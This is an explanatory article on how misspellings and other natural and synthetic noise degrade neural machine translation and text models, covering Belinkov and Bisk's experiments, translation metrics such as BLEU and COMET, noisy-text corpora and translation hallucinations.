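# Misspellings, natural noise and the robustness of machine translation and text models

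## Translation models, text units and translation scores

Robustness to noise is the degree to which a text-processing program keeps working when its input contains typos, misspellings and other non-standard forms. People write that way in emails, search boxes and social media posts, but engineers mostly train and test language software on edited prose. Robustness became an active research topic in machine translation in 2017 and 2018, when researchers found that errors that hardly trouble a human reader could ruin the output of the best neural translation systems.

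The standard illustration is a chain message that circulated on the internet in September 2003. It began "Aoccdrnig to a rscheearch at Cmabrigde Uinervtisy" and claimed, in the same spelling, that the order of the letters in a word does not matter so long as the first and last stay in place. Most people read it with little effort. *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) reports that on February 2, 2018, Google Translate turned a German version into output that included "it is clear to kenie Rlloe in which Reiehnfogle is advancing the boulders". The paper also tests three research systems on a jumbled German sentence. One that works letter by letter repeatedly mentioned the important features of "the Cambridge Universtten". Another, which works with pieces of words, copied most of the German into its English unchanged. A third, which builds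 whole words out of their letters, produced "a little bit of crude oil in a little bit of recycling". A native German speaker who had never seen the message translated the sentence without trouble.

The message overstates how well people read jumbled words. Matt Davis, who studies language at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, knew of no such research in the city; the effect goes back to Graham Rawlinson's 1976 thesis at the University of Nottingham. Davis cites an experiment in which people read words with reordered inner letters 11% more slowly. He adds that the message is unusually easy to read, because its short words barely change and the context makes the next word guessable. Jumbled by the same rule, the news sentence "A doctor has admitted the manslaughter of a teenage cancer patient" becomes "A dootcr has aimttded the magltheuansr of a tageene ceacnr pintaet",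 which is much harder to read. Jumbled letters slow human readers, but they made the translation systems of 2018 fail almost completely, because of how such systems learn and what units of text they take in.

### How a translation model learns

Neural machine translation (NMT) uses a single network that reads a source sentence and writes a target sentence. The usual design has two halves. An encoder turns the source sentence into a series of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each unit of text, and each vector reflects the unit's neighbors as well as the unit itself. A decoder then writes the translation one unit at a time. At each step it takes in the encoder's vectors and the units written so far, and gives every unit in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole translation y for a source sentence x is the product of these steps:

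p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | y₁, x) · p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) · …

Engineers train the network on parallel text, a large collection of sentences paired with human translations. For each pair, the training procedure computes the probability that the network assigns to the human translation, then adjusts the network's parameters slightly to raise that probability. Belinkov and Bisk trained one of their German systems on 210,000 sentence pairs from TED talks, about 4 million German words.

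This procedure takes no explicit account of spelling. The network learns to link "Studie" with "study" because the two often appear in paired sentences. It has no such evidence for "Stduie" unless that misspelling also appears in the training data, and in clean text it almost never does. A clean-trained model, one trained only on text without errors, therefore has to handle a misspelling through whatever accidental resemblance it bears to things in the training data.

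The encoder-decoder design has remained in use as the underlying networks have changed. *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (Peters and Martins, 2024) describes the move from recurrent networks, which process a sentence in order, to transformers, which relate all its positions at once. Early transformer systems learned a single language pair from scratch, while later ones such as NLLB-200 cover about 200 languages in one model. Many large language models have no separate encoder, so the source sentence goes into the prompt and the decoder generates the translation from there.

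A text classifier also begins by turning a text into vectors, but it then chooses one label from a short list, such as spam or not spam. A misspelling either changes that label or doesn't, and the share of correct labels (the accuracy) measures performance well enough. A translation model has no such list, because one source sentence has many good translations. A bad translation can also be wrong in one word or in all of them.

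### Words, subwords and characters

Before a network can process text, a program called a tokenizer has to cut it into units from a fixed list. If the units are whole words, the list will leave out many names, rare words, unusual inflections and typos. A word-based system replaces each of these with the same "unknown word" placeholder, which discards any information in the spelling. The third research system above still used whole words for its output, and its translation of the jumbled sentence contained two of these placeholders.

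Most systems since the mid-2010s use subwords instead. Byte-pair encoding (BPE), the usual way to learn the list of subwords, starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the neighboring pair that occurs most often in the training text, until the list reaches a chosen size. A common word ends up as one subword, while a rare word is split into several, so "unreadable" might become "un", "read" and "able". The German–English models that Peters and Martins tested have a list of about 58,000 subwords, and an English–French model uses on average 1.25 subwords per English word. Almost no words are unknown, because subwords can be combined to spell almost anything. But the merges reflect the spelling of the training text, so one wrong letter can break a familiar subword into several unfamiliar ones.

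Characters are the smallest of the three common units. A character-level model needs only a short list of symbols, has no unknown words, and can learn regularities in endings and stems. It is slower, though, because the same sentence becomes a much longer sequence. In Belinkov and Bisk's results, the character-level system failed on the jumbled sentence along with the others. This was one of their more surprising findings, since a misspelled word keeps most of its letters.

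### BLEU, chrF and COMET

Researchers who want to measure the damage that typos do need a number for translation quality. For two decades the usual one has been BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced in *BLEU* (2002). It compares a system's output with one or more human reference translations by counting shared sequences of one, two, three and four words. For each length n, the precision pₙ is the share of the output's n-word sequences that also occur in a reference. A word earns credit only as often as it occurs in a single reference, so an output that reads "the" seven times over scores 2/7 against "The cat is on the mat". The score is then

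BLEU = BP · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^¼

where BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 for an output longer than the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, with c the length of the output and r that of the reference. Most papers multiply the result by 100.

Suppose the reference is "the old doctor closed the small clinic in March". Two invented translations each get one word wrong, as BLEU counts it:

| Translation | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU |
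|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the old doctor closed the small clinic in April | 8/9 | 7/8 | 6/7 | 5/6 | 86 |
| the old doctor shut the small clinic in March | 8/9 | 6/8 | 4/7 | 2/6 | 60 |

The translation with the wrong month scores much higher because its error is at the end and breaks few word sequences, while the harmless synonym is in the middle and breaks many. Papineni and colleagues knew that BLEU scores for single sentences often differ from human judgments, and they intended the metric for whole test sets, where they expected these errors to average out. On about 500 sentences from Chinese news stories, BLEU ranked three commercial systems and two human translators in the same order as human judges did. The better of the two humans scored 26 against two references, and a human translator scored 35 against four. A BLEU score of 35 therefore does not mean that 35% of the translation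 is right, and scores from different test sets are not comparable.

chrF applies the same idea to sequences of characters. It combines the share of the output's character sequences that occur in the reference with the share of the reference's that occur in the output. If the reference has "closed" and the output "closes", BLEU gives the word no credit. chrF still counts four of its five two-letter sequences as matches, which makes it kinder to languages with many word endings.

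*COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) presents a metric of the same name that is itself a neural network. A pretrained multilingual model turns the source sentence, the system's output and the reference into vectors, and a further layer, trained on human quality judgments, turns the products and differences of these vectors into a score. A variant learns from pairs in which people preferred one translation to the other. On English–German pairs from a 2019 evaluation, the paper's figures imply that BLEU ranked the better translation higher about 62% of the time, chrF 66% and the best COMET model 71%, where chance would give 50%.

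COMET needs care in experiments with noise because it also takes the source sentence as input. Peters and Martins gave it the clean source even when the translation model had received the misspelled one, which keeps typos in the source from distorting the score. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) points out that differences in COMET scores are also not comparable between language directions or between different starting scores.

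In *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) studied how much a lost point matters. They used human judgments for 6,530 pairs of translation systems to measure how often people preferred the higher-scoring system at each size of score gap. The table shows the gap each score needs for a given rate of agreement with human preferences. The COMET figures are for its 2022 version.

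| Agreement with people | BLEU | chrF | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.39 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| 80% | 2.34 | 1.63 | 0.56 |
| 85% | 3.35 | 2.12 | 0.71 |
| 90% | never | 3.05 | 0.94 |

These are averages over many languages, and the results depend heavily on how closely related the two systems are. A gap of 2 BLEU points matched human preference about 90% of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, but about 55% of the time when the systems came from unrelated teams. A noise experiment compares one model with itself, on clean and on misspelled input, so the 90% figure is probably more relevant.

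A loss of 5 BLEU points is therefore large for the field. People who compared the two sets of translations would usually prefer the ones from clean text, though many single sentences might read equally well. The data of Kocmi and colleagues cannot be used to judge a loss of 20 points, since the BLEU gaps in their analysis reach only about 6. For a rough sense of scale, 16 points separated the best commercial system of the day from the better human translator in the 2002 experiment. The German score of the system that produced the crude oil translation fell from 35 to 9 when Belinkov and Bisk swapped two neighboring letters in each longer word. A 20-point loss from a score in the 30s probably leaves a reader with scattered correct phrases and no reliable idea of who did what. The same loss from 60 would be milder, but nobody has worked out by how much.

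### Accidental errors and chosen ones

Errors can occur at random, but an adversarial example is an input that someone has changed on purpose to make a model fail, although the right answer stays the same. The idea became prominent in image recognition, where changes too small for a person to notice can make a network misclassify a picture. In text, the change might be one letter in a film review, chosen because it switches the model's verdict from positive to negative.

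In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internal parameters and can use them to calculate which letter changes are likely to do the most harm. A black-box attacker doesn't have the parameters and often works by submitting altered texts and observing the output. Even a black-box attack is much stronger than random typos. A sentence of fifty letters has 1,250 variants that differ from it in exactly one letter (fifty positions, with twenty-five other letters for each). An attacker can try all of these and keep the one that does the most harm, while a random typo produces only one of them.

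Papers do not always make this distinction. Belinkov and Bisk call their method black-box adversarial training, though it takes its errors from fixed rules and lists of human mistakes and does not search for the ones that do the most harm.

### From spam filters to language models

Deliberate misspelling is older than neural translation. In the 2000s, spammers wrote words like "V1agra" so that filters would miss them but readers would still recognize them. But according to *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025), research on misspellings up to about 2010 mainly dealt with spelling correction and errors from scanned documents, and most online text was fairly well edited. Social media then brought more of the less edited text online, and neural networks changed the software used to process it.

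From 2017 to 2022, translation was the most active field for work on misspellings, by Sperduti and Moreo's count. At the start of this period, Belinkov and Bisk found that models trained on rule-generated errors still failed on human ones. By contrast, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, reported that training with a small amount of random errors helped models handle real ones from Wikipedia's edit logs, without hurting performance on clean text. The number of papers then fell as large language models arrived, probably because experiments with them are expensive.

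In 2024, Peters and Martins found that large multilingual and language models withstood typos far better than older systems, although the open ones used no technique designed to handle typos. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) reported that the scores of 18 open language models still dropped on translation and other tasks when the input contained simulated typing errors. In August 2026, Tao, Friedland and Kong's *When Is Noise Response Universal?* traced part of the problem to the tokenizer, which splits a word differently when one character changes. In October 2026, *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* examined errors made with the software that converts phonetic typing into Japanese script, a kind of error that earlier, mostly English tests had left out.

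## Natural and synthetic noise

Natural noise consists of errors that people really made, which researchers collect from sources such as Wikipedia's edit histories, language learners' essays and social media posts. Synthetic noise comes from a short program that damages clean text by a fixed rule, such as swapping two letters. Natural noise is the kind found in the text that translation systems process in use, but it is scarce and hard to sort. A program can make synthetic noise in any amount, and the experimenter knows exactly which words it changed.

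The labels "natural" and "synthetic" describe where an error came from, and the error itself may look the same either way. Sperduti and Moreo point out that a person could plausibly have typed almost any misspelling that a program generates. They add a third label, "hybrid", for real errors that researchers insert into otherwise correct sentences.

### Bad training data, dialect and "sooorry"

In machine translation, "noise" can also mean faulty sentence pairs in the training data, which harm the model itself, whereas a typo in a source sentence harms one translation. Khayrallah and Koehn (2018), in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, examined 200 German–English sentence pairs from a large crawl of multilingual websites. In 41% of the pairs the two sentences were not translations of each other, and in another 23% at least one sentence was in the wrong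 language. When they added an equal amount of the raw crawl data to a clean training set, the BLEU score of their neural system fell from 27.2 to 17.3, although an older statistical system gained a point. German sentences paired with unchanged copies of themselves did the most harm, because the network learned to copy its input. Khayrallah and Koehn contrast this noise in the training data with the typos studied by Belinkov and Bisk, which occur in the sentences a system has to translate.

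Dialect and deliberate spellings are harder to separate from errors. "Labor" and "labour" are both correct, so a system should handle them equally well. Someone who writes "sooorry" knows how to spell the word and adds letters for emphasis. Sociolinguists prefer the term "spelling variation" for such forms because "misspelling" implies that the writer made a mistake. The difference affects how a translation should be judged. If the source contains a typo, the system should translate the sentence as if it were spelled correctly. If it contains "sooorry", a good translator might stretch the French or German word too, in which case the ordinary translation of "sorry" is slightly wrong.

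Much of the field ignores this distinction. Lexical normalization replaces each non-standard word with its standard form, whether the word is a typo, an abbreviation or a playful spelling. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) gives the examples "tmrw" for "tomorrow" and "u" for "you". Normalization can also erase dialect that a translator would want to keep, for instance in a novel character's speech.

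### Tables of real mistakes

Belinkov and Bisk had no translated corpus with natural errors, so they built one from lists of errors that other researchers had collected. For French, they used a corpus of Wikipedia edits in which most corrections fixed a wrong accent, homophone or verb ending. For German, they combined Wikipedia edits with texts by language learners, because each collection was small. The Czech errors came from essays by non-native speakers, which experts had annotated by hand. The errors included confusions between similar consonants (z and s, g and k), wrong inflections and colloquial forms.

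They turned each collection into a table of the known misspellings of each word. They then replaced every word on the source side of the translation data that appeared in the table with one of its misspellings, chosen with equal probability, and left the other words unchanged.

| Language | Words in the table | Misspellings per word | Share of test words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 65,156 | 2.7 | 41% |
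| German | 1,344 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Czech | 6,036 | 2.6 | 51% |

Just 1,344 German words are enough to change 40% of a text because a small number of very common words make up much of any text, and many of them are in the table. Among words of more than four letters, the share of words changed drops to 25% in German and 32% in Czech.

The errors are real, but the resulting text is artificial. Hardly anyone misspells two words in five. An error that one person made once is as likely to appear as one that thousands make. The method also ignores context, so it can put a misspelling where nobody would have made it. Belinkov and Bisk replaced only single words, though some of their sources also listed errors spanning several words. Sperduti and Moreo therefore class this material as hybrid, but most papers on robustness, including Belinkov and Bisk's own, call it natural noise.

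### Four rules for making errors

Belinkov and Bisk also made synthetic noise with four rules:

- Swap exchanges two neighboring letters in a word but leaves the first and last letters in place, so it applies only to words of at least four letters.
- Middle Random shuffles all the letters between the first and the last, as in the Cambridge chain message.
- Fully Random shuffles every letter of every word.
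- Keyboard Typo replaces one letter in each word with a letter from a neighboring key.

The table below applies each rule to an invented English sentence. The last row uses an error table with two entries, "recieve" and "accross". Both are on a list of errors from Reddit comments in *MTNT* (Michel and Neubig, 2018).

| Source of noise | Result |
|---|---|
| None | they receive letters from across the border |
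| Swap | tehy reecive lettres form acorss the bodrer |
| Middle Random | tehy rieceve ltretes form asorcs the bedror |
| Fully Random | hyte ecvriee tsreelt mrfo sracos eth rdoebr |
| Keyboard Typo | thwy receibe lettets feom acrpss thr borfer |
| Natural-error table | they recieve letters from accross the border |

The rules change six or seven of the seven words, while the error table changes two. Differences in scores between these kinds of noise therefore partly reflect how many words each kind changes.

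All four rules also preserve word length. Three of them only rearrange letters, and Keyboard Typo replaces one letter with another. Swap can turn "receive" into "recieve", one of four possible results for that word, but none of the rules can turn "across" into "accross".

Belinkov and Bisk sorted about 40 of their German errors by hand. They attributed 34% to the sounds of the language and 32% to missing letters. The rest were wrong verb forms, swapped letters, added letters, spelling variants and other mistakes. The four synthetic noise rules cannot create missing-letter errors such as "Babysiter" or "sebst" (for "selbst"), because they never shorten a word.

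The synthetic rules miss sound-based errors for a different reason. They imitate typing slips, but many of these writers had trouble with spelling. German speakers pronounce a final d like a t, so a writer spelling by ear may put "Tud" for "Tut". The s at the start of "sieht" sounds like an English z, and someone wrote "zieht". Keyboard Typo would not make these substitutions because s and z are far apart on a German keyboard, as are t and d.

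The percentages are rough because, with only 40 examples, a share of 34% could easily be 20% or nearly 50% in the full collection. The categories also overlap. For example, "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem" counts as a sound-based error although it also lacks a letter. Part of the German material came from learners, so sound-based errors may be more common in it than in messages native speakers type in a hurry.

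Later researchers filled some of the gaps. Peters and Martins used rules that include dropping a letter, which covers many omissions, and doubling one, which covers errors like "accross". For Korean, where each written block combines several letters, they first split the blocks into the letters a typist keys in. More recent generators such as MulTypo follow the keyboard layouts of many languages, but a keyboard layout doesn't show which spellings sound alike. Belinkov and Bisk suggested that better synthetic noise would need rules about pronunciation and grammar, which differ by language.

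### Real text from Reddit and Twitter

Michel and Neubig built the MTNT corpus to test translation on naturally noisy text. They gathered Reddit comments in English, French and Japanese and paid professionals to translate the English comments into French and Japanese, and the French and Japanese comments into English. Each direction has a test set of about 1,000 sentences, which Michel and Neubig checked by hand because professional translations of noisy text varied in quality.

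Many Reddit comments are ordinary prose, so Michel and Neubig had to filter for the noisy ones. For English and French, they kept only comments with at least one word that never occurs in a large collection of clean text. They then trained a language model, which estimates how probable a text is, on the clean text and kept comments with a line that it rated less probable than 99% of the clean sentences. Finally, they removed the least strange comments and the strangest, such as pictures made out of letters.

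Even after this selection, misspellings are not very common. A commercial spelling checker found 2.18 errors per 100 tokens (words and punctuation marks) in the English test sentences that translators had put into French. That is ten times the rate of 0.21 in a standard set of news sentences, but only about one misspelling in every three sentences. The rate for French is 4.6, against 2.8 for French news, but the French checker seems to have counted names as errors, so both French rates are too high. Belinkov and Bisk used their tables to put far more errors than this into every sentence.

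Misspellings are only one of the difficulties in such text. Michel and Neubig also list slang ("tbh" for "to be honest"), spoken contractions ("chais pas" for "je ne sais pas"), dialect, masked swear words, emojis, missing words, Reddit jargon and comments that mix two languages. One French sentence in the corpus, "Moi faire la gueule dans le métro me manque, c'est grave ?", contains no misspellings. It means "I miss sulking in the underground, is that bad?", but Michel and Neubig's system translated it as saying that the writer doesn't know what is happening in the metro and that this is serious. The difficulty comes from the casual grammar and an idiom. The system had learned French mostly from parliamentary debates, where such remarks are unlikely. It is therefore unclear how much of a model's poor performance on MTNT comes from typos.

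*MultiLexNorm* (van der Goot, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021) pairs each noisy sentence with a clean version. It combines existing collections in 12 languages and language mixtures, mostly from Twitter, in which human annotators rewrote each post word by word. The English example "u hve to let ppl decide what dey want to do" becomes "you have to let people decide what they want to do", with four of its eleven words changed. *MultiLexNorm++* (2026) extends the benchmark to Asian languages.

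Peters and Martins used the English, Spanish and German collections, and give the share of noisy words as 6.9%, 7.7% and 8.9%. The English and Spanish figures match those of van der Goot and colleagues, whose table gives 17.96% for German and 8.9% for Croatian, so Peters and Martins may have copied the wrong row. Part of the higher German figure probably comes from capital letters. German capitalizes every noun, people on Twitter often don't, and the annotators corrected capitalization in German but not in English or Spanish. Across all 12 collections, the share of changed words runs from 6.9% in English to 37% in Turkish.

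Such figures depend on what annotators think needs correcting, and annotators don't always agree. Earlier studies of several of these languages found agreement between 0.59 and 0.91 on whether a word needed changing, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The organizers also had to impose rules. Annotators left "hahaha" unchanged but corrected a Spanish user's "sii peroo" to "sí pero". They did not add or remove whole words, so a sentence with a missing verb can count as clean.

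MTNT has reference translations but no clean versions of its sentences, while MultiLexNorm has clean versions but no translations. Peters and Martins knew of no corpus that had noisy sentences, corrected versions and human translations. This gap is the best argument for synthetic noise, despite its faults. Anyone can add errors to the source sentences of a translated test set and compare the scores with and without them, knowing that nothing else has changed.

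### Hard cases

The Swap rule always turns "from" into "form", as in the example above, because a four-letter word has only one pair of inner letters. A program that checks words against a dictionary will miss a typo that makes another real word, such as German "zieht" ("pulls") written for "sieht" ("sees"). These errors are probably rarer in MTNT than in Reddit comments at large, because Michel and Neubig kept only comments with at least one unknown word. The rest of the sentence usually makes the intended word clear. When it does not, a reader cannot tell that anything is wrong, and it would be unfair to blame a translation system for translating the word as written.

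Homophones add a further difficulty because people write them both by accident and on purpose. The French Wikipedia edits contain many accidental ones. In Chinese, where many characters share a pronunciation, internet users replace swear words with harmless characters that sound the same to get past censors. *Automatically Generating Chinese Homophone Words to Probe Machine Translation Estimation Systems* (Qian, Orăsan and colleagues, 2025) shows a furious post containing one such insult, which ChatGPT translated as "grass-mud horses" and Google Translate as "alpacas". An earlier study by the same group found that about half of Google's translations of Chinese microblog posts failed to convey the emotion properly, and that homophone slang was the most common cause. By a broad definition this is natural noise, since real people write this way, but a spelling corrector would not help because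 the characters are correctly written and intended.

Grammatical errors by non-native speakers fit the definition better but are harder to reproduce with the usual methods. Linguists often distinguish an error, which comes from not knowing the language well enough, from a mistake, which comes from tiredness or carelessness. A careless typist hits a different wrong key each time, while a learner who doesn't know a Czech case ending may get it wrong in every sentence. A word-by-word table can insert the wrong ending but can't reproduce learners' wrong word order or missing words. Some supposed errors are also matters of taste, such as "There are less people", which Michel and Neubig list as a grammatical error but many native speakers say.

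### How well people read jumbled words

Papers on robustness often argue that machines should cope with these errors because people do. The evidence goes back to Rawlinson's *The Significance of Letter Position in Word Recognition* (1976), which found that shuffling the middle letters of words had little effect on readers. *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres* (Rayner, White and colleagues, 2006) tracked people's eyes as they read sentences such as "The boy cuold not slove the probelm so he aksed for help". People read 255 words a minute on normal text and 227 when the swapped letters were in the middle of words, which is the 11% slowdown that Belinkov and Bisk cite. The rate fell to 189 with swaps at the ends of words and to 163 with swaps at the beginnings, a loss of 36%. Readers looked at words for longer and went back to them more often, but still answered questions about the sentences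 fairly well.

In *Eye movements when reading transposed text*, White, Johnson and colleagues (2008) compared swaps of inner letters ("porblem", "probelm") with swaps involving the first or last letter ("rpoblem", "problme"). Swaps involving an outer letter disrupted reading more, and those involving the first letter disrupted it most.

The 11% figure therefore supports less than people often claim. It comes from sentences in which only some words had jumbled letters, and in the example above each of those words has a single swap, which is a mild form of the Swap rule. Belinkov and Bisk applied Swap to every word of four letters or more, which would presumably slow readers more. Middle Random is harsher still. Keyboard Typo puts a wrong letter into the word, and readers find wrong letters harder than swapped ones. Fully Random moves the first letter of most words, and nothing in this research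 suggests that people could read a page of it. Belinkov and Bisk's evidence that people can understand their noisy text was one German speaker's translation of one sentence.

Reading experiments also measure something different from translation experiments. A person who struggles with a jumbled sentence slows down and rereads but usually understands it in the end, so the main effect is on reading time. A translation system takes about as long over a jumbled sentence as over a clean one, and the effect is on the quality of its output. Words per minute can't be converted into BLEU points. A fair comparison between people and machines would require giving human translators the same noisy sentences and scoring their work in the same way.

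Most of the reading research is on English, as Belinkov and Bisk note. They tested French, German and Czech, where word endings often carry grammatical information that English expresses with word order. The format of the text can also matter. *Reading without spaces* cites two earlier studies that combined jumbled letters with missing spaces and reached opposite results.

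## How badly misspellings damaged translation

Belinkov and Bisk translated TED talks from French, German and Czech into English, once from the clean text and once from each kind of noisy text. They scored every translation with BLEU against the same English reference. The test sets had between 800 and 1,400 sentences per language, and all the systems were trained on clean text.

The three systems use different units of text. char2char works with single characters. Nematus, a toolkit behind several of the best entries in translation competitions of the time, works with subwords from byte-pair encoding. charCNN works with whole words but computes each source word's vector from its letters, using a small network that scans six letters at a time. Belinkov and Bisk trained charCNN on TED talks. For the other two systems they used existing German and Czech models, so the table of BLEU scores has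 only one row for French, which is for charCNN.

| Language and system | Clean | Natural errors | Swap | Middle Random | Keyboard Typo | Fully Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, charCNN | 42.5 | 17.4 | 10.5 | 9.7 | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| German, charCNN | 34.8 | 14.0 | 9.3 | 8.4 | 6.4 | 1.0 |
| German, char2char | 30.0 | 12.7 | 5.7 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| German, Nematus | 34.2 | 10.7 | 3.4 | 5.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
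| Czech, charCNN | 26.0 | 10.2 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 7.1 | 1.5 |
| Czech, char2char | 25.7 | 11.4 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| Czech, Nematus | 29.7 | 11.9 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

The natural errors replaced 40% to 51% of the words and lowered scores by 14 to 25 BLEU points, more than half of each system's clean score. The near-zero scores in the last column, for fully scrambled text, are less interesting because people could not read that text either.

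Character-level translation gave little protection against misspellings. In German, natural errors lowered char2char's score by 17 points and Nematus's by 24, but char2char had scored lower on clean text, so the two ended only 2 points apart. In Czech, Nematus still scored slightly higher on the misspelled text.

How much a rule shuffled the letters inside a word made surprisingly little difference. Middle Random moves more letters than Swap, but their scores are close, and Nematus did slightly better with Middle Random. Belinkov and Bisk expected Keyboard Typo to be much easier than shuffling because most of the word stays intact. It was harder in every row but one, and it brought the German Nematus system's score almost to zero. This is probably partly because Keyboard Typo changes words of every length, while Swap and Middle Random skip words of fewer than four letters, which include the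 German articles. Keyboard Typo also introduces a letter that doesn't belong to the word, and Belinkov and Bisk suspected that this breaks patterns the system has learned.

### Tagging and translation in early 2017

Seven months before that paper first appeared, Heigold, Neumann and van Genabith (2017) reported similar failures on two tasks in *How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT*. The simpler task was morphological tagging, which means labeling each word with its part of speech and grammatical features such as number and tense. They used three kinds of synthetic noise: scrambling the inner letters of every word, swapping neighboring characters with a probability of 10% at each position, and replacing 10% of characters with random ones. A neural tagger trained on clean text correctly labeled about 95% of words in clean English text and about 80% under each kind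 of noise. An older statistical tagger scored 5 to 10 points lower than the neural taggers on noisy text.

Misspellings damaged translation far more than tagging. Heigold and colleagues point out that a tagger produces one label per word in the original order, while a translator has to reorder words and choose from a much larger vocabulary. They trained two German–English systems on standard competition data and tested them on news stories from 2016. One system took subwords as input and the other took characters, and both produced subwords.

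| German source text | Subword input, BLEU | Character input, BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 31.6 | 30.7 |
| Swaps, 5% probability per position | 19.8 | 25.0 |
| Random replacements, 5% of characters | 16.1 | 21.7 |
| Inner letters of all words scrambled | 3.6 | 5.4 |

In a text with six-letter words, the average length Heigold and colleagues assume, random replacement at a rate of 5% per character damages about one word in four (1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%). This halved the subword system's score. The character system lost roughly half as much as the subword system to swaps and a bit over half as much to replacements, a clearer advantage than character models had in Belinkov and Bisk's tests. Neither system coped with scrambling.

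### Google Translate and a spelling checker

Both groups also tested a commercial system. In February 2017 Heigold and colleagues gave Google Translate an English sentence about paying for a restaurant meal by card, and it produced a perfect German translation. They then swapped neighboring characters in seven places. Google copied "ot", "whne" and "ym" into the German. It translated "no", a misspelling of "on", as "nicht" ("not"), which made the phrase about the total on the receipt meaningless. Another swap turned $10.74 into $1.074, an error they admit a human reader would not have caught.

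By February 2018, Belinkov and Bisk had run a larger test. They translated texts with and without natural errors with Google Translate, then ran Google's spelling checker over the noisy texts and accepted its first suggestion for every mistake it detected.

| Source language | Clean, BLEU | Natural errors, BLEU | Errors after spelling correction, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 43.3 | 16.7 | 21.4 |
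| German | 38.7 | 18.6 | 25.0 |
| Czech | 26.5 | 12.3 | 11.2 |

Google Translate lost between 52% and 61% of its score, about as much as the research systems, even though Google presumably had far more training data. Spelling correction recovered less than a fifth of the loss in French and about a third in German, but it made the translation slightly worse in Czech.

The difference between the languages comes partly from grammar. For French and German, the checker often had a single suggestion. Czech words have many endings, so the checker often had a long list of forms to suggest, and the first could easily be the wrong one. Many of the French errors were probably hard to detect because the collection is full of homophones and wrong verb endings, which are often real words.

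The test also always accepted the spelling checker's first suggestion, whereas a person looking at the list would choose better. With two words in five wrong, there was little correct text nearby to help anyone choose. The test therefore shows that a 2018 spelling checker could not automatically repair badly damaged text, but it is weaker evidence about a message with one or two typos.

### Copying, repetition and invented text

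On the jumbled German chain message, the models failed in ways that BLEU scores don't show. Nematus copied most of the German and got some of the other words wrong, turning "speilt", a jumbled form of "spielt" (here "matters"), into "splashed" and "Cambrdige" into "Cambrant". char2char used the same phrase about Cambridge twice in one sentence, and charCNN wrote grammatical English about crude oil and recycling.

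Copying is the least dangerous of these failures, because an English reader who finds "Buhcstbaen" in a translation knows that something is missing and can ask about it. Repetition is also easy to spot. Fluent text about the wrong subject is more dangerous, because a reader who doesn't know the source language may have no reason to doubt it.

Researchers call such output hallucination. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues used the word for translations "completely untethered from the source material" in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2018). They developed a way to produce hallucinations and found that many common variants of neural translation models were susceptible. Later work divides hallucinations into two types. Detached hallucinations are mostly fluent but have little or nothing to do with the source, while oscillatory ones repeat words and phrases that the source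 does not repeat. The output about Cambridge is oscillatory, and the one about crude oil has features of both types.

This kind of failure is possible because the decoder predicts each word from the words it has already produced as well as from the source. If misspellings make the source vectors uninformative, the decoder can still predict likely next words from the earlier ones, so the output can stay grammatical even when it no longer reflects the source.

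Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, linked hallucinations that follow small changes in the source text to a theory that neural networks have to memorize rare training examples to do well. On this account, a model can translate an unusual training sentence correctly because it has memorized the sentence rather than learned how its parts fit together. A small change to the sentence can then make the model hallucinate.

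Models rarely hallucinate on clean text, so researchers often provoke hallucinations. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) describes an experiment on English–Chinese translation that used 50,000 sentence pairs from the model's training data. The English sentences were changed slightly, for example by adding a random token at the beginning, which earlier researchers had found to be a reliable trigger. A translation counted as a hallucination if it was very different from the translation of the unchanged sentence. However, provoked hallucinations may not be representative of those that occur in use. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) point out that existing detection methods fell short when models were not encouraged to hallucinate.

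Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, tested whether such small changes still had this effect on large models. Earlier studies had used small systems trained on one pair of languages. This one used three sizes of M2M-100, a model that translates directly between 100 languages; SMaLL100, a compact model derived from the largest of them; and ChatGPT as of March 2023. The systems translated Wikipedia text from English into 31 languages. The changes to the English were misspelled words, a frequent token inserted at the beginning, and wrong capitalization.

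They tested for hallucinations in two steps. First they kept only source sentences whose clean translations all scored above 9 on spBLEU, a variant of BLEU that is fairer to languages with little training data, and from these they took the 20% that the systems translated best on average. Then they counted a hallucination whenever the translation of the changed sentence scored below 3.

Very few translations met that test. The highest average rate was about 3 in 1,000, for the largest M2M-100 model on languages with little training data. On the five languages with the most data, ChatGPT and all three M2M-100 models produced no hallucinations. Larger models did not reliably hallucinate less. When translating into Asturian, the largest M2M-100 model hallucinated much more often than the smallest. Sentences that a model initially translated well were almost as likely to lead to hallucinations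 as the others.

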